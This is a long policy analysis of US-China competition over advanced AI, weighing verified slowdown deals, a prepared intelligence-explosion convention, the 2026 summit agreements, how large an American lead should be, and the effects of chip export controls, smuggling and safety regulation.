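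*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a plan in which the US and China make a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions. They spend the next decade on alignment and on spreading the power of AI widely, and try to keep their decisions reversible. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments and auditors would track major chip shipments and monitor large data centres. The plan would also prevent any one company or country from having sole control of superintelligence.

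According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short third-party summary, audited sites would account for 98.5% of chips under Plan A. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at the level of human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment. Companies would then deploy millions of AIs at that level. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes that governments would have about ten years before large amounts of computing power became impossible to track.

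That window closes because better algorithms make hidden chips more useful. Suppose one country secretly held all of the missing 1.5% of chips. A project that needed every chip in the world for a month would take that country more than five and a half years. But if better algorithms halved the required computation each year, the same project would take about eight months after three years of progress. Hidden chips that were harmless at the start of the agreement could therefore become dangerous before it ended, so inspectors would have to keep improving.

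Plan A would leave ordinary computers largely unaffected. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the plan mainly regulates chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Hundreds of cheap chips are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly.

If inspectors found a breach, the other country could speed up its own research or turn to sabotage. Buteau says the scenario considers both among the alternatives to a deal. The threat of either would help keep the agreement in place, and it would be more convincing early on, while both countries could still restart quickly.

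The plan would gradually give up much of the American lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject. Beijing, however, would object to a deal that kept a decisive American advantage, because it would see the deal as containment backed by inspections. Verification cannot settle this dispute because it can only show whether countries are keeping to terms they have already accepted.

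The long timetable might help, because closing the gap over ten years would give the United States time to ask for something in return at each stage, such as limits on China's forces near Taiwan. It would also be less alarming than a sudden loss of the lead. However, the agreement would have to survive at least three American presidential elections, and a president who opposed it could end it halfway, after China had gained much of what it wanted.

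Plan A's slowdown would still bring very rapid change. By the middle of the 2030s, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold during that decade, or roughly 70% a year. At that pace, even small differences in growth rates would matter. If the American economy grew by 80% a year and China's by 60%, the American economy would more than triple relative to China's in ten years. Equal access to AI models would not prevent this if one country had more robots, energy or factories, so the agreement might also need to limit those or share the gains.

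The same reader thinks the plan takes too much for granted about politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must manage together with China. A government that believed this might take over the AI companies, which would change who was negotiating and what they wanted.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China. It would cap the computation used in training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. Stopping progress would delay a breakaway for longer than Plan A's managed growth would, but both countries would give up more of the benefits of AI. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect forbidden research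 than large training runs, because a few people can develop a better algorithm without a large data centre.

### Preparing a convention in advance

Governments may not accept any of these limits until the danger is obvious, and by then there may be little time to negotiate. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill (2026) suggests that they prepare now for an international convention that would start automatically when AI crosses a defined threshold of capability. According to the abstract, the countries would discuss investment in safety, the protection of democracy, economic power in a world that needs little human labour, new resources on Earth and in space, and whether AI systems should have rights. The aim is to use the short period before some countries become irreversibly stronger than others.

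Past negotiations show how much preparation can matter. Countries spent nine years drafting the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect only in 1994, twelve years after they finished. But in July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, because years of earlier talks had made their disagreements clear. If automated research ran at three times today's speed, developers would make three years of progress at today's pace during one year of talks, so a quick agreement would be very valuable.

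Another advantage of agreeing early is that a country has more reason to accept fair rules when it does not know whether it will be ahead at the threshold than when it is already winning. In 2026 this advantage was limited because the United States was ahead and expected to stay ahead.

The threshold is the weakest part of the design. Both countries would have to trust the way AI capability was measured, but they already disagree about how far apart their models are. An unreleased model could also cross the threshold without other governments knowing. If the threshold were too low, members might meet before they took the danger seriously, and if it were too high, they might have no time left to act. The convention would also limit nothing until its members agreed on rules, and it would depend on them to punish violations.

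In a related note for Forethought, MacAskill argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the automation of AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Countries would then give up less, and companies might object less. The restrictions would also target the capability most likely to let one party suddenly pull ahead. MacAskill is uncertain whether restricting capabilities selectively is technically possible, and a model that is good at ordinary programming may well be useful for AI research too.

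### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but they did not agree to any limit on the AI their countries could build. They ordered further talks at their Beijing summit in May. In Washington in September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

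The incident channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. On 19 November, the day of the leaders' third meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel were still unsettled.

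Such a channel would do little to reveal a secret breakaway, since each government would decide what to report. It would also fail if either government refused to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The dialogue may be more useful. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese testers learned to trust the same tests, they would have a basis for the capability thresholds that MacAskill's convention needs. The governments had planned the next exchange for November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*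 (2026) describes the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen but no separate session of the dialogue.

Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI start major military operations by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would also be very hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Aarne and Petrie suggest that special chips might one day prove that a drone needs human approval. But an army would have to show, without revealing how the rest of the drone worked, that it could not quickly replace the chip in a war.

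With Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, the leaders also declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. But *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from China's state-run Global Times, argues that three-way arms negotiations would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than America's or Russia's. Someone who wants a stable balance might agree for now, since China may need more submarines or mobile launchers to be sure its weapons would survive an attack.

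Both governments want to reduce the risks of AI, but they disagree about how far cooperation should go. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle it. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but both sides promised to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

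Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to negotiate limits. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Washington can share incident reports and testing methods without giving up that advantage, but a balance-of-power guarantee or Plan A would require it to let the advantage shrink.

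## What is a lead worth to someone who wants a stable balance?

Someone who wants a stable balance of power need not want the United States and China to be equal in AI, because one country can be somewhat ahead without being able to dominate the other. An American lead could make such a balance easier to reach and keep, or it could grow into dominance, depending on how large the lead is and what Washington does with it.

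### What a lead can do for a balance

A modest lead gives the United States a margin for error. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have differed by several months, so a government that aimed for exact equality might fall behind without knowing it. If estimates could be wrong by three months in either direction, the United States would need a measured lead of three months to be sure it was not behind. A lead that small would be of little use for coercing China, since American leaders could not be sure it existed. But Chinese leaders might want a three-month lead for the same reason, and only one country can have it.

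In his newsletter Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives an example of what falling far behind could mean. If China had much better models, it might break into American banks and brokerage accounts and erase people's savings. The United States could hardly respond with nuclear weapons, and it could not hack China in return because the same models would protect Chinese systems. Smith uses this example to explain why Americans should care about the lead, but China would be just as exposed if the United States were far ahead. He accepts that a large, sustained lead for either country might upset the balance between them.

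A lead would also give the United States more time to react if China broke an agreement. In the earlier example, a secret project needs 12 months to overpower a rival that takes four months to notice it and six to respond, so two countries that start level each have two months to spare. If the United States were six months ahead and development were otherwise frozen, a secret Chinese project that made a month of progress each month would need 18 months, leaving the United States eight months to spare. But an American project would need only six months, and China would respond four months too late.

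More generally, if a country must be B months ahead to overpower its rival, and the rival takes T months to notice a breach and respond, both countries are safe only if the lead is no larger than B − T. In the example, that is two months. If better monitoring cut T from four months to one, the limit would rise to five months. Good verification would let the United States keep more of its lead without making the balance unstable. China's nuclear deterrent might make the real limit higher.

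Supporters of a large lead also expect it to help in negotiations. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. Washington could offer Beijing chips, access to models or a promise to slow down, but none would be worth much if China already had the equivalent.

But an offer gives Washington leverage only if Beijing wants it. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were still ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips. China also has leverage. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Washington is wary of provoking Beijing into restricting exports of rare earths, which American companies use in missiles and drones. It adds that the American AI boom relies on data-centre components from China. A lead in models does not remove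 these dependencies, so the United States would have less bargaining power than the gap in AI suggests.

### How a lead can get in the way

Anthropic thinks cooperation is most promising when the United States is far ahead, but Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that it makes most sense when the two countries are level. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may as well run, but two runners who start level would do better to call off the race.

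For example, suppose each government values dominating its rival at 1, being dominated at 0 and a balance at 0.6. It should accept a balance if its chance of winning is below 60%. At even odds, both governments would accept. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, it would refuse, however much China wanted a balance. A larger lead therefore makes China more willing to negotiate but the United States less willing. Goldstein and Salib add that the leader has even more reason to speed up if each further step ahead is worth more than the last, as it would be in an intelligence explosion.

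This argument assumes that both governments know they are nearly even in AI and dislike the risk of losing. Both might keep racing if each believed it was slightly ahead, and either might if it was willing to gamble for dominance. Near-parity makes an agreement more attractive to the United States, but it does not guarantee one.

American behaviour in 2026 fits the prediction that a leading country will be reluctant to limit itself. At the September summit where he agreed to the channel for reporting AI incidents, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Even supporters of a slowdown want to keep the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk from AI,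 but Amodei expects coordination to provide this time without the United States losing its lead. NDTV quotes his call for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", partly by denying China advanced chips.

Anthropic's vision of success also includes no point at which the United States gives up its advantage. The company describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. In its favourable scenario, the American lead attracts allies, who then strengthen it. That would suit someone who wants primacy, but someone who wants a balance would have to hope that Washington eventually accepts a smaller lead in return for something else.

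Beijing has reason to see cooperation on these terms as containment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. After the US Commerce Department tightened its chip-rental rules in November, the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted the Chinese scholar He Weiwen as saying that the United States had to take concrete steps to undo the damage. State media have an incentive to exaggerate such grievances, so these articles are weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would refuse in private. But the complaint is easy to understand, because an American plan to slow down that also restricts China's chips would leave China just as far behind.

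A lead might also tempt a government to use it, even if that government had planned to give it up. Goldstein and Salib warn that the first country with very powerful military AI would have an incentive to use it before its rival caught up. In this respect, a temporary lead is more dangerous than a permanent one, because a leader that waits loses the chance to use it. A president who built a lead to negotiate might change his mind once he could win without negotiating, and his successor might not agree with the plan.

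### Would a larger lead produce a deal?

Anthropic and Noah Smith both consider China more likely to cooperate if it is far behind, but neither says it will cooperate only then. Smith attributes this to the Chinese Communist Party's "power-seeking nature". A party that seeks power might accept limits on AI when it was losing, but it might also reject any limit that kept it in second place.

China's agreement to the September dialogue shows that it will cooperate in small ways without being one or two years behind, but talks and incident reports require it to give up little. Someone who wants a stable balance cares most about limits on China's AI, and the claim that a larger lead would make Beijing accept them remains untested.

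Friedman's objection to Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, suggests that no size of lead would be acceptable to both governments. Washington would reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would reject any that kept a decisive American lead. He thinks the plan is based on confusing a shared interest in avoiding disaster with a bargain that both governments would want to keep. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI from an international consortium that exposed their research and limited their armed forces.

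Plan A is not confident either. According to Friedman, its individual estimates of the chance that the plan happens range from 3% to 15%, and it estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2% to 8% chance that the plan is adopted and survives its first decade in good shape.

A simple bargaining model helps show what a larger lead would change. Suppose the two countries are dividing future power worth 1. Without a deal, the United States expects a share w and China expects 1 − w, but racing lowers each country's expected payoff by c because of the risk of war or loss of control. The United States will accept any share above w − c. China will accept any deal that leaves it more than 1 − w − c, so the American share must be below w + c.

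If w is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the two countries can agree on any American share between 0.5 and 0.7. If a larger lead raises w to 0.85, they can agree on a share between 0.75 and 0.95. The range is equally wide, so the larger lead improves America's terms without making an agreement easier to find. It also rules out an equal division, which was only just possible with the smaller lead. If both governments took the shared danger more seriously and c rose to 0.2, the range would double. Convincing both governments that the race is dangerous might therefore help them reach an agreement more than a larger lead would.

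In effect, Friedman objects that politics narrows this range. Suppose w is 0.6 but Congress would reject any American share below 0.75. China would concede at most 0.7, so there would be no deal. A larger lead could then make a deal possible, though a less equal one, because China might accept Congress's demand if its own prospects were worse. But if the Chinese Communist Party would reject any Chinese share below 0.4, whatever its prospects, the larger lead would not produce a deal.

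Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept part of Friedman's objection and part of Anthropic's argument. They believe China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. On this view, the lead is useful because Washington can threaten to extend it. The threat would work only if Beijing also believed that Washington would end the restrictions once there was a deal, since China would otherwise gain nothing by agreeing.

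### Three arms-control negotiations

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 partly because the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have kept them until international controls were working. It also refused to give up its veto over the punishment of violators, and it tested its own bomb three years later. Even a monopoly may not persuade a rival to accept controls if the rival expects to catch up. But Stalin might have refused foreign inspectors on any terms, even if the Soviet Union had had as many bombs as the United States. The United States also had only about ten bombs in 1946, which limited the threat its monopoly posed.

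The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements when they were close to parity. In 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles, President Johnson proposed freezing both countries' strategic forces. Moscow showed no interest in a freeze that would have kept it behind. Formal talks began in 1969, after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and in 1972 the two countries limited missile defences and froze their numbers of missile launchers.

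The timing supports Goldstein and Salib, but other things had changed besides parity. Satellites could now reliably count missile silos, and the United States had started to build a missile defence system that American officials regarded as a bargaining chip. A lead in one area may therefore have helped produce an agreement between countries that were roughly equal overall.

SALT I also shows how a country can lose a lead it does not trade. The United States was ahead in fitting several independently targeted warheads to one missile. It offered to ban such warheads only with on-site inspections that Moscow was bound to refuse, and SALT I left them unlimited. Within about three years the Soviet Union was deploying its own, on larger missiles that could carry more. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American negotiations, later regretted not thinking through the consequences. A ban might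 have been impossible anyway, since the Soviet Union made no acceptable offer either.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good example of a balance with unequal shares. The United States could have outbuilt Japan, but it opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large warships, half of them under construction. Japan wanted battleship tonnage equal to 70% of America's but settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left the smaller Japanese fleet fairly secure in its own waters. So a country may accept a permanent disadvantage if it would lose a race and the agreement protects what it cares about most.

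The naval treaty partly answers Friedman, because the negotiators reached a deal by adding a second issue. A sovereignty guarantee that protected China's nuclear deterrent might help produce a deal over AI in the same way. But Japan's acceptance of the treaty did not last. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those instead. Countries that limited training runs might similarly compete on algorithms.

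Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a lead from the effects of Stalin's suspicion or Japan's finances. The two successful agreements also covered weapons that each side could count and took years to build. A few hidden ships in 1922 or missiles in 1972 would hardly have changed the balance, but a single hidden AI project might change it.

### A worked comparison

The invented numbers below illustrate how the value of a lead depends on what a person wants and on what Washington does with the lead. Of the four possible outcomes, "catastrophe" covers both nuclear war and a loss of control. The first two columns of numbers give each outcome's value to someone who wants American primacy and to someone who wants a balance. The other columns give its probability under three policies.

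| Outcome | Value to someone who wants primacy | Value to someone who wants a balance | Small lead | Large lead, kept | Large lead, traded for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dominance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Balance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chinese dominance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The expected value of a policy is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the person who wants primacy, moving from a small lead to a large one raises the expected value from 0.48 to 0.65. For the person who wants a balance, the same move lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45. Chinese dominance and catastrophe both become less likely, but the large lead mostly replaces balance with American dominance. If Washington trades the large lead for an agreement, the expected value for the person who wants a balance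 rises to 0.62, which is higher than with the small lead.

Both people might therefore support building a large lead, but they would disagree about what to do with it. The person who wants primacy values the trade at only 0.60 and keeping the lead at 0.65, so they would rather keep it. If people who want primacy are in charge at that point, they will probably not make the trade. Someone who wants a balance should therefore prefer a large lead to a small one only if the chance of a trade is above about 56%.

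Other changes to the numbers would alter the conclusion. If the second person valued American dominance at more than 0.72 instead of 0.4, a large lead would be better than a small one even if Washington kept it. The same would be true if the large lead gave safety researchers enough time to cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.23 to 0.10, and the chance of balance rose by the same amount. The large lead would then be worth 0.58 to that person.

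The comparison also leaves out an agreement made while the lead is still small. If such an agreement gave probabilities of 0.17, 0.55, 0.08 and 0.20, in the order of the table, it would be worth 0.63 to the person who wants a balance. That is about the same as the later trade, but the early agreement avoids the risk that Washington would build the large lead and then keep it.

### Size, timing and use

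Bauschard distinguishes between enough technological and military capability to deter aggression and an overwhelming advantage, and asks how China would react to the latter. For someone who wants a balance, the right US lead is large enough to allow for measurement error and protect against a Chinese breakaway, but small enough to leave China time to respond to an American one. The American lead in models in 2026 might fit this description while AI improves steadily, but it would be far too large if automated research produced years of progress in a few months.

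The best time to trade a lead for an agreement depends on whether the lead is growing. If Chinese developers are catching up, Washington will have less to offer each year. If the lead is growing, waiting would bring the United States better terms, but those terms would be further from a balance. China might then prefer an early agreement, as Aarne and Petrie would expect, but American leaders would see the least need for one while their lead was growing.

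The United States does not have to give up its whole lead at once. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either country could reverse, such as conditionally relaxing export controls. If the United States planned to give up a 12-month lead in four equal steps and caught China cheating after the second, it would still be six months ahead. China would face the opposite risk, since Washington could accept China's early concessions and then abandon the later steps.

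Some kinds of lead are easier to trade than others. An American company that gave China a model's weights could never take them back, and chips sold to China would stay there. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. A lead in compute therefore suits a gradual bargain better than a lead in models. A lead in military use may be the hardest to trade, since an army would have to reveal what it could do before a rival could judge what the army was giving up.

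The United States would also have to make its own promises believable. Friedman recommends domestic legislation that could survive a change of leadership. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would accept new rules only if all or most members of an agreement had signed them, so that no president could suddenly release American chips from the limits. To trade away its lead in compute, Washington would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies help make advanced chips and whose governments have their own interests.

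Joint control would require the United States to do more than reduce its lead. In their 2025 article, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American-Chinese laboratory that the two countries would control equally, with each taking an equal share of the profits in tax. The laboratory would have to remain the best in the world, or each country would worry that the other was doing better work in secret. The larger the American lead, the more the United States would have to contribute for the same half share, so a lead that might persuade China to join would also give the United States a reason to stay out.

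The table compares what a lead is worth under each of the four aims.

| Aim | What a lead is for | Preferred size | What the US should do with it | What would defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting primacy | Staying clearly stronger than every rival | As large as possible | Keep it | Rivals copy American AI, unite against the US or attack |
| Temporary lead | Time for safety research and a strong negotiating position | Large, perhaps one to two years | Spend it on caution, then give some of it up | Washington keeps it, or China refuses the terms |
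| Lasting balance | Protection against a Chinese breakaway, and something to trade | Small enough for China to respond to an American breakaway | Reduce it in stages as verification improves | AI research speeds up suddenly, or Washington will not trade |
| Joint or international control | A reason for China to join | Enough to make membership attractive | Hand the most advanced work to the joint body | The US becomes strong enough to ignore that body |

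By late 2026, the American government had given people who want a lasting balance little reason to expect it to trade its lead for one. After the Shenzhen summit, AsiaOne reports, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Negotiating about safety while treating the lead as a separate matter could still reduce the risk of accidents, but it would not use the lead to create a balance. Someone with the values in the worked example should therefore prefer a small lead until Washington shows that it is willing to trade a larger one.

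## What should be given up to keep a lead?

The United States can lengthen its lead by slowing China down or by speeding itself up. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous capability in 36 months and Chinese developers in 42. Either slowing China by six months or speeding up the United States by six months would double the lead to 12 months. But speeding up the United States would bring the capability in 30 months, giving safety researchers and governments six months less to prepare. Slowing China would leave them the full 36 months, though Beijing is more likely to see it as an attack.

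The value of a measure therefore depends on how many months it adds to the lead, but also on how it affects safety and the overall speed of AI progress, and on how threatening it looks to China.

### Export controls and their leaks

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

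The controls did not cause all of this gap. American companies also spend far more on data centres, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Statements from Chinese companies are more direct evidence that the controls work. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These companies want to buy the chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. Chinese officials more often call the controls futile, but they have a reason to play the shortage down.

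Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of the country's total. Court cases and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of these. Epoch AI based its estimate both on chips that disappeared from legal supply chains and on the number and size of sellers in China. It had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, so its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims that its count of China's compute is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

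If the compute used for the best models grows 3.2-fold to tenfold a year, China would have been roughly two to five months further behind without the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates widen that range to one to nine months. Stopping smugglers would be cheap by comparison. Astral Codex Ten puts the US government's budget for this work at about $50 million a year. In one case, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware.

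### The H200 decisions

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip closely related to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and chips that passed through the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25% tariff.

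Few chips reached China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

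At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. They would have increased China's end-of-2025 compute by about 4% and shortened the American lead in models by a week or two. The chips in Hong Kong would have increased that compute by about a third and shortened the lead by one and a half to three months. Beijing's refusal therefore protected the American lead in 2026 more than Washington's licence conditions did.

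Selling better chips without limits could have a much larger effect. Before the H200 decision, Astral Codex Ten cited a projection that selling China the most cost-effective chip available would reduce the American advantage in newly added compute from between 10- and 30-fold to about twofold. If the advantage in total compute eventually fell from tenfold to twofold, the lead would shrink by eight to 17 months. Nvidia asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

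### Renting what China could not buy

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. An October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover renting time on them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia and its neighbours soon became leading importers of these chips. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity abroad to provide 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later.

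A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced US chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences unless the buyer has an American parent company.

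If the rule worked perfectly and China found no replacement, losing 24% of its compute would put it another one and a half to three months behind. But Beijing could probably make up much of the loss by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested reasons to let Chinese companies keep renting chips. Renting lets Washington see what these companies are doing, keeps them as customers of American cloud services, and preserves access that Washington can threaten to withdraw. The last reason matters to anyone who hopes to trade a lead for an agreement, although a Chinese company that lost access would keep any model it had already trained on rented chips.

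These controls change who gets chips more than how fast AI advances. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. Kress replied that demand from other customers would make up for the loss. If she is right, chips that would have gone to Chinese companies will go mostly to American ones, and frontier AI may even advance slightly faster.

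Beijing regards the controls as hostile. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the United States had "abused export controls" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, Beijing chose not to retaliate with minerals and said it would keep its own export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January 2027 (Global Times, *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*, 2026). This suspension is shorter than the previous one, which lasted a year, so Beijing can renew the threat soon.

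### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can then spend the income on developing better chips. The economic reasoning is sound, and the researcher Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China was aggressively seeking self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

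But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 strategy and the state's main chip investment fund are older than the controls. Beijing also restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed its sale, as it had with the weaker H20 in 2025. So allowing American sales would not have given Nvidia the whole Chinese market. Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American chips, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the controls.

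Controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace American chips with its own. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei could produce only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028. Machine controls add little to the lead at first, because they limit future factories rather than today's chips. They may be worth more in the 2030s, but they also threaten China's economy beyond AI, since the same factories can make chips for cars and phones.

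### Protecting models from theft and copying

Better security slows a rival without taking away anything it was entitled to, so it should look less threatening than a ban on selling it chips. It also makes AI safer by keeping dangerous models from criminals. It is uncertain how many months security would add to the lead, because nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying. Security would matter most once AI did most AI research.

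Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that unauthorised distillation is illegal and to help American companies share information about it. It says Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Stricter checks on customers would make such copying harder, though they would inconvenience honest users. Limits on compute would also help, because distillation needs chips.

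### What safety rules cost

The US government and AI companies often argue that regulation could make the US lose the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law.

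Astral Codex Ten estimates the cost of the main AI safety proposals of 2025, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have annual budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million, so the essay assumes $25 million for a large company. It projects that GPT-6 will cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much.

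The essay cites people at AI companies who said that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true cost about tenfold, to 1%. It adds another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. An American compute advantage of 10 to 1 would then fall to about 9.8 to 1, which would shorten the lead in models by only three to six days at the growth rates above.

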